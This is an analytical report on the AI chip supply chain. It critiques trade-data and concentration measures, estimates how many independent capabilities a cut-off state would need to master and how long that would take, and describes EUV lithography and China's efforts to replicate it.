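Customs authorities everywhere use the same product codes, the Harmonized System, down to six digits. Code 848620 covers machines for making semiconductor devices or integrated circuits. World trade under it came to $73.6 billion in 2022, according to the Observatory of Economic Complexity's *848620 (Harmonized System 2007 for 6-digit)*. The code includes both EUV machines and much less advanced equipment. U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *The tariff classification of maskless UV laser beam lithography systems* (2025) assigns the same six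 digits to a line of Dutch laser writers for microfabrication.

Countries can add their own digits to the international six-digit trade codes. The tariff listing on HTSHub shows that China has separate codes for argon fluoride, immersion and EUV lithography machines. Chinese customs officers can therefore tell these tools apart, but the six-digit data that researchers use to compare countries groups them together. If China went from making no immersion machines to exporting a few, that data would show only a small change in a large total.

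The codes also mix industries. *China Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Import Analysis* notes that the codes for chipmaking equipment include machines for making solar panels, of which Chinese firms are the largest producers, and leave out some tools that chip factories use. The WTO calls its list of AI-enabling goods non-exhaustive, and the annex to its *World Trade Report 2025* (2025) includes oxygen, electrical switches, and plugs and sockets. One code on the list covers unwrought gallium, germanium, indium, niobium and vanadium together. A country's strength in these categories is evidence of a large electrical and chemical industry, which helps, but weak evidence that it can build frontier chips.

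Customs data record where a machine was shipped from, which may not be the country whose government can stop the sale. American toolmakers have moved production to Southeast Asia, and Applied Materials and KLA both manufacture in Singapore. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chip tool makers booked record 2025 revenues*, which draws on a Nikkei analysis, Chinese customs recorded $2 billion of chip tools shipped directly from the United States in 2025 and $5.7 billion from Singapore. Silverado's *China's Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment (SME) Imports Hit Record Levels in 2025* (2026) puts the United States' share at 9 per cent of a $51.1 billion total, or about $4.6 billion. Both figures for the United States are far below the nearly $19 billion that KrASIA's *China snaps up US chip tools via Southeast Asia* says the three largest American toolmakers earned in China in fiscal 2025.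 Servicing may explain part of the gap. But an index based on exports attributes capabilities to Singapore that belong largely to American firms, and American export rules can still apply to technology shipped from there.

China spent a record $51.1 billion on foreign chipmaking equipment, and lithography machines were the largest part of it. China also specialises in about two thirds of the AI-enabling goods. Both can be true because the export index doesn't subtract what a country imports to make its exports, so a Chinese memory chip made on Japanese and Dutch machines counts in full.

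The complexity study's data also end in 2023, only a year after the main American controls, so any progress that Chinese firms have made because of the controls would mostly be missing from its index. The WTO's *Making trade and AI work together to the benefit of all* (2026) puts trade in AI-enabling goods at $3.43 trillion in 2024 and $4.18 trillion in 2025.

### Concentration from models to minerals

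Market shares get around the coarseness of customs codes, since an analyst can draw the market around a single product. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, a working paper from the State University of New York, puts many layers of the AI supply chain on the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), which competition authorities use to judge mergers. It is the sum of squared market shares,

HHI = 10,000 × (s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²)

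where each s is a supplier's share as a fraction. A monopoly scores 10,000. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized suppliers that would produce the same score. American merger guidelines treat anything above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

| Layer | Largest share | HHI | Equivalent number of equal suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of frontier AI models | 19% (one firm) | about 1,150 | 8.7 |
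| Cloud computing | 63% (three firms) | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| Chip design software | 74% (three firms) | 2,030 | 4.9 |
| HBM | 57% (SK Hynix) | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Advanced packaging | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Gallium production | 99% (China) | 9,804 | 1.0 |
| EUV lithography | 100% (ASML) | about 10,000 | 1.0 |

Akimitsu mainly finds that concentration is low among the AI developers who get most of the attention from competition authorities and much higher among the physical inputs. The broad pattern looks right, but the individual scores vary in quality, and Akimitsu labels them accordingly. The figure for models, for instance, comes from one platform that routes users' requests to different models. The 8,100 for packaging is the square of TSMC's 90 per cent share and omits the other 10 per cent, which would add at most 100 points. It probably matters more that the 90 per cent refers to CoWoS,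 TSMC's name for its own packaging process.

Concentration scores can change a lot without any change in which firms could cut off a buyer. The HBM figure matches the shares that Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026) reports for the last quarter of 2025. The same calculation gives 4,762 for the second quarter of 2025 and 3,913 for the second quarter of 2026, because Samsung gained on SK Hynix. Concentration fell by 849 points in a year, but the same three firms still had the whole market, so a state that all three refused to supply would have been no better off. Meanwhile, the Chinese firm CXMT went from 4 to 10 per cent of the market for DRAM, the type of memory stacked to make HBM. An index of HBM sales does not include a new supplier until it sells some HBM.

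For a cut-off state, the number of firms matters less than the number of governments that would have to agree to refuse to supply it. The HHI for HBM is 4,174 by firm but 6,682 by the supplier's home country, because two of the three firms are South Korean. If South Korea and the United States act together, it is in effect 10,000. Chip design software has the lowest HHI of any chipmaking step in the table, yet in 2025 the American government was able to restrict it for more than a month with a licensing requirement. Akimitsu reports the same contrast between firms and countries for AI model developers, whose HHI is about 500 by firm and about 5,500 by country.

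The HHI also depends on how the analyst defines the market. Five firms hold 70 per cent of the overall market for wafer-fabrication equipment. If they were equal in size, the HHI would be only 980, well below the guideline for a highly concentrated market, even though this market includes EUV lithography, which has an HHI of 10,000 on its own. Akimitsu argues for using the narrow markets because users have no substitute for a given manufacturing step. That is true of a factory designed for EUV, but a state that has never had EUV machines can use repeated exposures with older ones, so its relevant market is wider.

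### Price and loss of supply

A monopolist can do harm by raising its price or by refusing to sell. Akimitsu argues that for the minerals in AI hardware only the refusal is dangerous. Let θ be the share of a product's cost that goes on one input:

θ = p × x / C

where p is the input's price, x the quantity needed per unit and C the cost of the unit. A 1 per cent rise in p then raises C by θ per cent. Suppose, to invent a figure, that gallium accounts for 0.01 per cent of the cost of a chip that needs it. If the price of gallium rises tenfold, the chip costs 0.09 per cent more, which nobody will notice. But if the factory can't get any gallium, it can't make the chip at any price. Hence China's restrictions on gallium exports since 2023 matter because of the supply they can remove, even though the metal is cheap.

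This is also why statistics by value are a poor guide to importance. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* notes that final-product statistics often miss the strategic significance of firms that supply light-sensitive coatings, wafers and industrial gases. A complexity index does not help much either, since it counts specialisations but does not measure whether production would stop without them.

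Although Akimitsu does not draw this conclusion, the cost-share argument implies that a cut-off state can tolerate a very inefficient way of making an input that is a tiny part of a chip's cost. With the same invented figure, gallium produced at home for a hundred times the world price would add about 1 per cent to the cost of the chip. The state can also stockpile a cheap input years in advance. Once cost is no obstacle, the remaining questions are whether the state can make the input at all and how long it would take to learn.

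The HHI is of little use for estimating how long a state would need to replicate a foreign supplier's product. Gallium and EUV lithography have scores within 2 per cent of each other, but gallium is much easier to replicate. It occurs as a trace in aluminium ore, and Akimitsu reports that refineries can recover it by adding a circuit to operating plants. Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan all produced it until cheaper Chinese gallium drove them out of the market. The HHI for gallium rose from 9,401 in 2020 to 9,804 in 2025 as the last production outside China stopped, but recovering the metal did not become any harder. Only ASML has ever sold an EUV machine. If the two scores measured replication time, restarting a known process would take about as long as repeating the work of ASML and Zeiss.

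High concentration can have causes other than technical difficulty. Akimitsu lists several reasons why private firms do not build rival refineries. A newcomer needs assured supplies and buyers, the incumbent can cut its price until the newcomer fails, and the incumbent has lower costs because it has been learning for longer. An embargo weakens the first two obstacles for firms inside the embargoed country, because foreign competitors can no longer undercut them there and their customers cannot buy from abroad. The head start in learning remains, and for lithography it is presumably very large. An HHI measured under open trade therefore does not separate the concentration that would persist in a closed economy from the concentration that would not.

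### A single score for vulnerability

Pirrone, Fricano and Fazio (2025), in *Quantifying Systemic Vulnerability in the Foundation Model Industry*, take the further step of combining such figures into one number, using an O-ring formula. They treat large AI models as the product of five inputs and give each a vulnerability V between 0 and 1. The index is

1 − (1 − V₁)^α₁ × (1 − V₂)^α₂ × … × (1 − V₅)^α₅

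where the exponents α are weights that add up to 1. If any input has a V of 1, the whole index is 1.

The researchers calculated the five vulnerabilities from 15 indicators. For compute, they used the concentration of advanced chip factories (0.708), Taiwan's share of leading-edge capacity (0.92) and the concentration of accelerator design (0.868), and gave Taiwan's share half the weight. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, searched for the data and suggested weights, and the researchers checked every output against the original sources. They also calculated a version with equal weights.

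| Input | Vulnerability (chosen weights) | Weight in the index | Vulnerability (equal weights) | Weight in the index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | 0.854 | 0.40 | 0.832 | 0.20 |
| Energy | 0.900 | 0.30 | 0.667 | 0.20 |
| Capital | 0.525 | 0.15 | 0.460 | 0.20 |
| Talent | 0.537 | 0.10 | 0.518 | 0.20 |
| Data | 0.293 | 0.05 | 0.202 | 0.20 |

Pirrone and colleagues report an index of 0.823 with the chosen weights and 0.549 with equal weights, but applying their formula to the figures in the table gives 0.811 and 0.590. The discrepancy is too large to be rounding, and it arises in the last step, since the five vulnerabilities do follow from the 15 indicators. The error makes the index look more sensitive to the weights than it is, because the gap between the two versions is 0.22, not 0.27.

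The researchers varied every indicator by up to 20 per cent in 10,000 simulations. In these, 95 per cent of the results fell between 0.763 and 0.868 with their chosen weights and between 0.467 and 0.626 with equal weights. The ranges do not overlap, so the choice of weights affects the answer more than data errors of that size would. The researchers call their weights preliminary and suggest that a panel of experts should set them.

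A third version is the least convincing. The researchers dropped the two indicators they trusted least, on elite talent and energy efficiency, and the index rose to 1.000, which they think strengthens their case. The index rose because the two remaining energy indicators are growth rates, and the method gives them the maximum score whenever AI's electricity use or emissions grow faster than the world's. AI's electricity use was growing by 15 per cent a year and world production by 4 per cent, so energy scored 1 and the other indicators had no effect on the result. But a small consumer's use can grow faster than total supply for years, and by Akimitsu's figures, data centres used 4.4 per cent of American electricity in 2023. A score of 1 in the formula also means that the industry can produce nothing, yet the study lists seven leading models that six developers had released in the preceding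 three months.

The formula uses only part of Kremer's model. Its weights add up to 1, which makes it a kind of average, so adding more inputs of the same strength does not change the result. In Kremer's model every task multiplies the whole, so more tasks mean more risk. Without the weights, the five strengths in the first column would multiply to 0.002 and the index would be 0.998. An index of this kind cannot be used to test whether a longer supply chain is harder to rebuild, because length has no effect on it.

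Pirrone and colleagues also measure a different kind of exposure, which is how badly the loss of an input would hurt the firms that now train AI models. They pool Chinese and American developers, although export controls affect them very differently. Their estimate that a new foundry takes three to five years and more than $20 billion is the closest their study comes to a replication time, but it covers building the plant, not developing the machines inside it. Their high compute score doesn't add independent support to Akimitsu's figures, because both rest largely on the same facts about TSMC, Taiwan and Nvidia.

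## How many independent capabilities the supply chain contains

Nobody has published an agreed count of the capabilities needed to make an AI accelerator. Existing inventories count components, industries, machines, materials or suppliers, and their totals range from three to about 100,000. The waiting-time calculation needs the number of capabilities a cut-off state would have to learn separately. No inventory gives that number directly, but together they put limits on it.

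### Counting at different grains

Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* gives the coarsest count, dividing an accelerator into advanced logic wafers, HBM and advanced packaging. These three components are enough for Epoch AI, a research group, to estimate how much of the world's chip capacity AI uses. They are a poor guide to replication, because each one depends on many toolmakers and chemical firms.

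Two 2021 studies each divide the supply chain into seven parts, and several later maps draw on them. *The Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Khan, Mann and Peterson, 2021) was written for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. *Strengthening the Global Semiconductor Value Chain* (Varas, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2021) was written for Boston Consulting Group (BCG) and the Semiconductor Industry Association, the trade body of American chip companies. Varas and colleagues list research, design, wafer fabrication, packaging and testing, design software with circuit blocks, equipment, and materials. Khan and colleagues instead treat design, fabrication and packaging as one part, separate the software from the circuit blocks, and add the distribution of finished chips.

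Khan and colleagues rate countries on 42 kinds of chipmaking tool. Four of these are ion implanters, which shoot charged atoms into silicon to change its electrical properties. Varas and colleagues count more than 50 classes of equipment and as many as 300 inputs to fabrication. They also report that a single machine, ASML's EUV system, contains about 100,000 parts from over 5,000 suppliers.

| What the inventory counts | Number | Source |
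|---|---|---|
| Components of an accelerator | 3 | Epoch AI |
| Parts of the supply chain | 7 | Varas and colleagues; Khan and colleagues |
| Kinds of chipmaking tool | 42 | Khan and colleagues |
| Classes of equipment | over 50 | Varas and colleagues |
| Inputs to wafer fabrication | up to 300 | Varas and colleagues |
| Operations on one wafer | 400 to 1,400 | Varas and colleagues |
| Suppliers to one EUV machine | over 5,000 | Varas and colleagues |
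| Parts in one EUV machine | about 100,000 | Varas and colleagues |

Chip industry publications use another figure, from Varas and colleagues (2021), who found more than 50 points in the chain where a single region holds 65 per cent or more of the world market. Of these, 38 are types of equipment, with American firms leading in 23, Japanese firms in 12 and European firms in three. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *Emerging Resilience in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2024) repeats the 2021 count without updating it. A 2024 BCG briefing of the same title defines a chokepoint as any step that meets the 65 per cent threshold.

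That definition is both too loose and too strict. A region with 66 per cent of a market qualifies even though a third of the supply lies elsewhere. Lin's *Beyond TSMC and EUV* gives Tokyo Electron 60 per cent and Lam Research 36 per cent of the market for machines that etch insulating films, based on data from around 2021. Neither Japan nor the United States passes the threshold, so the step is not counted, yet the two governments together could stop 96 per cent of the supply. The threshold also ignores how hard a product is to make. Lin points out that a few countries make nearly all the furnaces that grow silicon crystals, though these are fairly simple machines.

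Newer inventories have better data but do not settle the number of independent capabilities. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Updated Supply Chain Explorer for Advanced Semiconductors* replaces 2019 market shares with 2024 ones and adds shares for individual companies. The company figures are more useful here because the same few companies appear across many kinds of tool. If one firm can make ten of the 42, those ten may not require ten independent capabilities.

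### A test for independence

Two steps are independent if mastering one does not materially shorten the time needed for the other. Let T(B) be the time a cut-off state needs to master step B from its present industrial base, and T(B after A) the time it needs if it has already mastered step A. The proportion of time saved is

S = 1 − T(B after A) / T(B)

Two steps are independent if S is near 0 in both directions, and they are the same capability if it is near 1. For values in between, a cut-off of one third seems reasonable, so two steps count as one if mastering either would reduce the time needed to master the other by a third or more.

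Two steps can be independent even if one has to wait for the other. Chemists can test a photoresist (the light-sensitive coating) once they have a lithography machine, but they still have to learn the chemistry separately.

Nobody has measured S for any pair of steps in chipmaking. The available evidence is indirect, such as whether the same firms perform both steps and what happened when a firm tried to move from one to the other.

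Immersion DUV and EUV machines both move a wafer on a stage under a patterned beam, and both must align each layer with the ones below it to within a few nanometres. They differ in how they make and steer the light. An EUV source fires a carbon dioxide laser at droplets of molten tin. Air and glass absorb EUV light, so the machine works in a vacuum and uses mirrors instead of lenses. A state that had mastered immersion would already have working stages and alignment systems, but if separate teams develop all the parts at once, the slowest part determines when the machine is finished. The source and the mirrors are probably the slowest parts, so a head start on the stages would save little time.

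Immersion and EUV lithography look like separate capabilities. Nikon sells immersion machines, with about 9 per cent of the market in Lin's data, and built experimental EUV machines in the 2000s, but it never brought one to market. It may have stopped because it saw no room for a second supplier, which would not deter a government under embargo. EUV itself is probably more than one capability, since knowing how to polish mirrors does not help with vaporising tin.

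Photoresists and etching gases are an easier case. Photoresists are complex organic mixtures, and Varas and colleagues put Japanese firms' share of the world market at 90 per cent. The etching gas C4F6 is a small fluorine compound that chipmakers use for memory and some advanced logic. In 2019 Japan supplied 40 per cent of it, Russia 25 per cent and South Korea 23 per cent. Russia therefore made the gas in quantity without being a significant supplier of photoresist. South Korea made it too, but still faced a crisis that year when Japan restricted photoresist exports. The leading firms also differ. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* lists JSR, Tokyo Ohka Kogyo and Shin-Etsu for photoresists, and Linde, Air Liquide and Air Products for industrial gases. Both fields need skill in removing trace impurities, but that is unlikely to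 save a third of the time.

An independent capability isn't necessarily hard to build, though. Varas and colleagues estimate that if one of the three main sources of the gas C4F6 disappeared for good, other places would need two to three years to replace it. C4F6 counts as a separate capability but would probably add almost nothing to the total wait.

Memory stacking and logic packaging count as one capability, because mastering either would probably save well over a third of the time needed to master the other. HBM makers do the first and TSMC leads in the second, but the work is similar. A memory firm thins its DRAM dies, connects them through vertical metal-filled holes and bonds them in a stack. A packaging firm bonds those stacks and the logic dies to a silicon base with its own vertical connections. Both have to etch deep holes, fill them with copper, handle very thin wafers and align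 thousands of tiny contacts. They also use related machines, since most advanced packaging tools are adapted fabrication tools, as CSET notes in its analysis of 2024 market shares.

Making the DRAM dies inside the stack is a separate capability, since a logic factory cannot simply switch to making memory. OECD's *The chip landscape* stresses that there is little scope to shift production between fabrication plants.

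The same reasoning shortens the list of tools. Applied Materials sells machines for deposition, etching, polishing and heat treatment, and China's Naura makes nearly every kind of tool except lithography, according to *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, a study by the consultancy Rhodium Group (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026). Many of these machines are vacuum chambers with precise control of gas, heat and plasma, so experience with one should help with the next. A firm's range is only weak evidence of this, however, because firms also add products by acquiring other companies. Applied Materials got its ion implanters by buying Varian Semiconductor in 2011, which doesn't show that engineers who knew etching could have worked out implantation.

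### Which states can supply which layers

The table shows how far firms in six states supply 12 main layers of the chain. "Yes" means that firms based there supply the layer to the standard leading accelerators need. "Partly" means that they supply an older, weaker or unproven version, a small volume, or only some of the range. A dash means that they sell little or nothing. The marks are judgements based on the market shares in Khan and colleagues, Lin and CSET, and on Goujon and colleagues for the most recent position in logic and memory.

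| Layer | United States | Taiwan | South Korea | Japan | Netherlands | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerator design | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | – | Partly |
| Design software | Yes | – | – | Partly | – | Partly |
| Advanced logic fabrication | Partly | Yes | Yes | – | – | Partly |
| HBM | Yes | – | Yes | – | – | Partly |
| Advanced packaging | Partly | Yes | Partly | – | – | Partly |
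| EUV lithography | – | – | – | – | Yes | – |
| Immersion DUV lithography | – | – | – | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Deposition and etching tools | Yes | – | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Inspection tools | Yes | – | – | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Photoresist-coating machines | – | – | Partly | Yes | – | Partly |
| Silicon wafers | – | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | Partly |
| Photoresist | Partly | – | Partly | Yes | – | Partly |

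Japan is at the frontier in six layers of the supply chain, the most of any country, and the United States is in five. Neither could make an accelerator alone, because Japan has no supplier of advanced logic or HBM and the United States has no supplier of lithography machines or silicon wafers. Intel is the hardest firm to classify because it makes advanced logic chips but mostly its own designs, so the United States gets a "partly" for advanced logic.

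China has no layer at the frontier and only one dash. An industry executive quoted by KrASIA similarly said that every foreign chipmaking tool, material and component has a Chinese version, though not always one as durable, reliable or fast. EUV is an exception if "version" means something a factory can buy. A state in China's position has to improve many things it already makes badly, while Taiwan would have to start most of the tool and material industries from nothing. Improving existing products is probably easier, because a weak domestic supplier already has engineers and customers.

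The table assigns firms to the country of their headquarters, which makes some states look more capable than they are. Khan and colleagues warn that headquarters may not show where the capability is. Micron, an American firm, makes much of its memory in Asia. The Netherlands gets a "yes" for EUV, but only 32 per cent of the suppliers to ASML's machine are Dutch. Varas and colleagues list German optics, German lasers, British vacuum pumps and a light source from an ASML subsidiary in the United States among its parts. Every "yes" in the table describes a firm that can buy what it needs from abroad, so none meets the standard of isolated replication.

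Adding more countries to the table would change the picture less than adding more layers of the supply chain. EconPol's *Mutual Dependencies in the Global Semiconductor Value Chain* finds that nine countries dominate trade in chipmaking materials and equipment. Germany, which supplies optics, lasers and wafers, is the most important one missing from the table.

### What self-sufficiency would cost

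The main published estimate comes from an April 2021 study by Varas and colleagues, who considered a world in which every major region had its own firms at each layer of the chain and enough capacity to meet its own 2019 demand for all kinds of chips. They estimated that this would cost $900–1,225 billion upfront worldwide, including $350–420 billion for the United States and $175–250 billion for China. It would also add $45–125 billion a year in running costs and raise chip prices by 35–65 per cent.

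The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members sell worldwide and would lose from a split market, co-published the study. The study recommends $20–50 billion in American subsidies for new factories, which looks small beside a trillion dollars. In a policy submission the same month, the Semiconductor Industry Association (2021) used the trillion-dollar figure to argue for open trade. BCG's 2024 briefing still used the 2021 range, even though the world buys far more chips now than in 2019.

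The estimate includes $755–785 billion for factories, packaging plants and their equipment. That is too high for isolated replication, because a state that wanted only accelerators would need a small part of that capacity. Developing the designs, software and machines accounts for $130–400 billion, or between a seventh and a third of the total. This part, which corresponds to learning, is too low because it leaves out projects that fail, and a state with no foreign suppliers should expect many failures.

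Even so, money doesn't look like the main obstacle for a large economy. China's bill of $175–250 billion equals three to five years of its spending on foreign chipmaking equipment at the 2025 rate. Development time may be a more useful measure than cost. The research budget assumes that new suppliers would need five to 15 years before they had anything to sell.

### Between 20 and 100 capabilities

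A low count merges everything that plausibly draws on the same skills. It also leaves out EUV, since a state that wants volume production, not parity, can try to manage with repeated immersion exposures. Grouping the published inventories in this way gives 20 capabilities:

- Design: design software; accelerator design, including circuit blocks.
- Chipmaking: the logic process; the DRAM process; stacking and packaging.
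- Lithography: the scanner with its stages; the light source; the lenses; photoresist-coating machines; photomasks, the plates that carry the circuit pattern.
- Other tools: deposition and dry etching; ion implantation and heat treatment; wet cleaning and polishing; inspection; testing and assembly.
- Materials: silicon wafers; photoresist; gases and deposition chemicals; wet chemicals and polishing slurries; packaging materials.

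A high count treats each entry in Khan and colleagues' tables as a separate capability. If we drop the four kinds of tool that an accelerator can most easily do without, 38 kinds remain. Nine groups of materials, three chipmaking processes, design software, circuit blocks and accelerator design bring the total to 53. The EUV machine, however, should count as more than one capability. Most of its 5,000 suppliers presumably make things that any advanced industrial country could make, such as frames, cables and valves. But if one in a hundred makes something that a newcomer would have to learn from scratch, the machine contains about 50 capabilities, and the total is roughly 100.

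That one-in-a-hundred figure is a guess and the weakest part of the range. If it were five in a hundred, the total would be about 300. But the expected wait is not very sensitive to errors of this kind. If each capability takes an average of five years and has its own team, the expected wait is 18 years for 20 capabilities, 26 for 100 and 31 for 300.

The number of capabilities matters much more for the chance of finishing early. The table gives the chance that a state has mastered every capability by a given year, again assuming each takes five years on average.

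| Years since the cut-off | 20 capabilities | 100 capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5% | close to 0 |
| 15 | 36% | 0.6% |
| 20 | 69% | 16% |
| 25 | 87% | 51% |
| 30 | 95% | 78% |

A government that relied on chokepoints for 15 years would face a one-in-three risk of failure at the low estimate of the number of capabilities and almost none at the high estimate. The dispute over that number therefore matters, even though it changes the average by only eight years.

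The estimates for 20 broad capabilities and 100 narrow ones are also closer than they look. Merging ten kinds of vacuum tool into one entry reduces the count, but the merged entry takes longer to master than any single tool. An estimate based on fewer capabilities should therefore assume a longer time for each. If the 20 broad capabilities took an average of 7.2 years instead of five, the expected wait would be 26 years, the same as for the 100 narrow ones. Five years is the bottom of Varas and colleagues' range for development. At ten years each, the expected waits double to 36 years for the 20 capabilities and 52 for the 100.

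But no serious candidate would start from nothing. A state that already had three quarters of the capabilities would lack 5 out of 20, or 25 out of 100. If each missing capability took five years on average, the expected wait for all of them would fall to 11 years in the first case and 19 in the second. These estimates are probably too optimistic, because they treat the missing quarter as no harder than the rest. China has spent decades and a great deal of public money on its chip industry, so the gaps that remain are likely to be the difficult ones.

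## Attempts to replace foreign lithography machines and other fabrication tools

In 2025 Chinese chip factories bought 35 per cent of their equipment from domestic makers, up from about 10 per cent three years earlier, according to industry association data in Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*. The domestic share passed 40 per cent in etching and thin-film deposition but was 18 per cent in lithography, where most of the domestic machines were for older chips or packaging. No Chinese firm sells an EUV machine, and immersion DUV machines went into small-scale production in China only in 2026.

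### How an EUV machine works

A lithography machine projects a shrunken image of a mask, the plate that carries the circuit pattern, onto a wafer. The finest line that it can print in one exposure is about

R = k × λ / NA

where λ is the wavelength of the light, NA (numerical aperture) measures how wide a cone of light the optics can focus, and k depends on the factory's technique but cannot fall below 0.25 for dense lines. In air, NA cannot exceed 1. Immersion machines put a layer of water between the lens and the wafer, which raises NA to 1.35, so with 193-nanometre light they can print lines down to about 36 nanometres. Standard EUV machines have an NA of only 0.33, but their light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. The formula gives a limit of 10 nanometres, and ASML's *EUV lithography systems* quotes 13 in practice.

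ASML and Semiconductor Technology from A to Z, a teaching website, give similar descriptions of how that light is made.

1. A generator fires droplets of molten tin, each about 20 micrometres across, into a vacuum chamber at 70 metres a second. It produces 50,000 of them every second.
2. A weak laser pulse flattens each droplet into a disc, which gives the next pulse a larger target.
3. A much stronger pulse, from a carbon dioxide laser with an average power of about 20 kilowatts, heats the disc to several hundred thousand degrees. The tin becomes a plasma, a gas of charged particles, and gives off EUV light.
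4. A curved mirror collects the light and sends it into the optics. The rest of the optics are also mirrors, and the whole path lies in a vacuum.
5. The light bounces off the mask, which is itself a patterned mirror, and further mirrors shrink the image.
6. The mask and the wafer ride on stages that move in step under a narrow strip of light. Engineers call the error in lining up one layer with those below it overlay.
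7. The light changes the photoresist on the wafer, a developer washes part of it away, and an etching machine cuts the exposed pattern into the film underneath.

The mirrors are as hard to make as the light source. According to ASML's *Lenses and mirrors*, each has more than 100 layers of material and a surface smooth to less than the thickness of an atom. If a mirror were enlarged to the size of Germany, it would have no bump higher than a millimetre.

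Even the best EUV mirrors reflect only about 70 per cent of the light. In a standard machine the light makes about 11 reflections between the source and the wafer, counting the mask, so only 0.7^11, or 2 per cent, arrives. If each mirror reflected 65 per cent instead, 0.9 per cent would arrive and every exposure would take more than twice as long. The losses multiply, as in Kremer's model, so a country with slightly worse mirrors needs a much stronger source to compensate.

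### Source power and uptime

An EUV source can count as a success in the laboratory once it emits light of the right wavelength. For factory use, it also needs enough power to deliver the fixed dose of light that the resist must absorb quickly, and high uptime, the share of hours when the machine can operate.

ASML's strongest commercial EUV light source delivers 600 watts, according to van Gerven's *ASML hits 1,000 W in EUV source proof of concept* (2026), and the company's machines expose about 220 wafers an hour. In February 2026 ASML showed a 1,000-watt source that doubles the number of droplets and flattens each with two pulses instead of one. The company expects this to raise output to 330 wafers an hour by 2030, according to a Reuters story published by CGTN, *ASML unveils EUV light source advance that could yield 50% more chips* (2026).

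Uptime depends largely on keeping tin off the mirrors. Tin splatter is one reason EUV took years longer than planned to reach factories, according to Heise's *EUV Lithography*. The flattening pulse reduces the splatter, and technicians can take the chamber apart for cleaning. Bits&Chips' *Tracing the path of light through an EUV scanner* reports that ASML's sources now typically run for well over a year before the collector mirror needs replacing.

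Even with ample money, ASML took from 2011 to 2017 to raise the power of its light sources from about 10 watts to 250 watts, roughly what chipmakers wanted for volume production.

### How ASML became the only supplier

ASML did not invent EUV lithography or develop it alone. The Japanese engineer Hiroo Kinoshita did the pioneering work in the 1980s. In the 1990s Intel decided to invest about a billion dollars in the technology, and in 1997 it set up a consortium of competing companies that paid American national laboratories to develop it, as SPIE's *Hiroo Kinoshita* recounts. ASML started its own programme that year, and in 1998 it formed a European consortium with Zeiss and Oxford Instruments, according to ASML's *Making EUV*.

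Nikon and Canon were major lithography makers at the time, and with no embargo against them, they could buy parts anywhere. But the American government refused to let them license the consortium's research, for fear of helping Japanese competitors, though it did admit ASML. In 2001 ASML bought Silicon Valley Group, an American lithography maker that also had access to the research, and in 2013 it bought Cymer, which made the light sources. VerWey (2024) concludes in *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography* that acquisitions can remake competition in an industry with so few firms.

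ASML had a working EUV prototype in 2001 and installed machines at research partners from 2006. Samsung and TSMC brought the first commercial processes into use in 2018 and 2019, and ASML nearly ran out of money before then, according to Heise's *China is said to have a functioning EUV lithography system*. Intel, Samsung and TSMC had bought shares in ASML in 2012 and paid for some of the research. Nikon and Canon had their own programmes in Japan but no comparable backing from customers. Canon later turned to nanoimprint, which The Economist's *Race on to build complex machines producing AI chips* describes as stamping the pattern onto the wafer like a printing press.

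Nikon and Canon, two of the most experienced lithography firms in the world, may have given up on EUV for commercial rather than technical reasons. Each would have had to spend billions, without access to the American research, to share a market of perhaps five customers. A sensible firm could decline that bet even if it expected the machine to work. A government under embargo could ignore the size of the market, but it would lack the free access ASML had throughout to Zeiss, the German laser maker Trumpf and thousands of other suppliers.

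### The Shenzhen prototype and the new light sources

Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) described a Chinese EUV machine in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen. A team that included former ASML engineers finished it in early 2025. It gave off EUV light but had not produced a working chip. It filled nearly a whole factory floor because attempts to make it as small as ASML's machine, which is about the size of a school bus, had failed.

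The team took components from older ASML machines and bought others second-hand, sometimes through intermediaries that hid the buyer. The prototype also contains export-restricted parts from Nikon and Canon. About 100 recent graduates take apart and reassemble lithography parts, with a camera over each desk, and earn a bonus when they succeed. Some recruits work under false names.

The government wanted working chips from the prototype by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. Reuters relied on unnamed sources for its story. The Global Times, a newspaper aligned with the Communist Party, attacked the story but did not deny that the laboratory existed, as Asia Times points out. By August 2026 the machine had still not exposed a wafer, according to Tom's Hardware.

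At least three other Chinese groups have published figures for light sources:

- Lin Nan, who worked at ASML from 2015 to 2021, leads a team that converted 3.42 per cent of its laser's energy into EUV light. Commercial machines need about 5.5 per cent, so Lin's method would take 1.6 times the laser power for the same light. Efficiency is also a measurement per pulse, which doesn't show that the laser can fire 50,000 times a second for months.
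- Zhao Yongpeng's team at the Harbin Institute of Technology reportedly reached about 100 watts with a method that adds an electrical discharge to the laser. Some analysts told Asia Times that the physics makes this hard to scale up, which is why it usually serves for inspecting masks.
- Langdao Silex, a startup, showed a source of just over 15 watts in Shanghai in October 2026. It claims that 90 per cent of the components are Chinese, and Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, puts mass production three to five years away.

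Langdao's 15-watt source has a fortieth of the power of ASML's 600-watt source. A machine that used it but otherwise matched ASML's would expose about six wafers an hour. If it ran half the time and each wafer needed 14 EUV exposures, it would finish about 1,900 wafers a year. The good factory from the earlier yield example would get about 49,000 working H200-sized dies from those wafers, and the struggling factory about 1,900. If the machine cost $250 million, roughly what ASML charges, and lasted five years, it would add about $27,000 to the cost of each wafer. That is about $1,000 per working die in the good factory, for accelerators that sell for tens of thousands of dollars.

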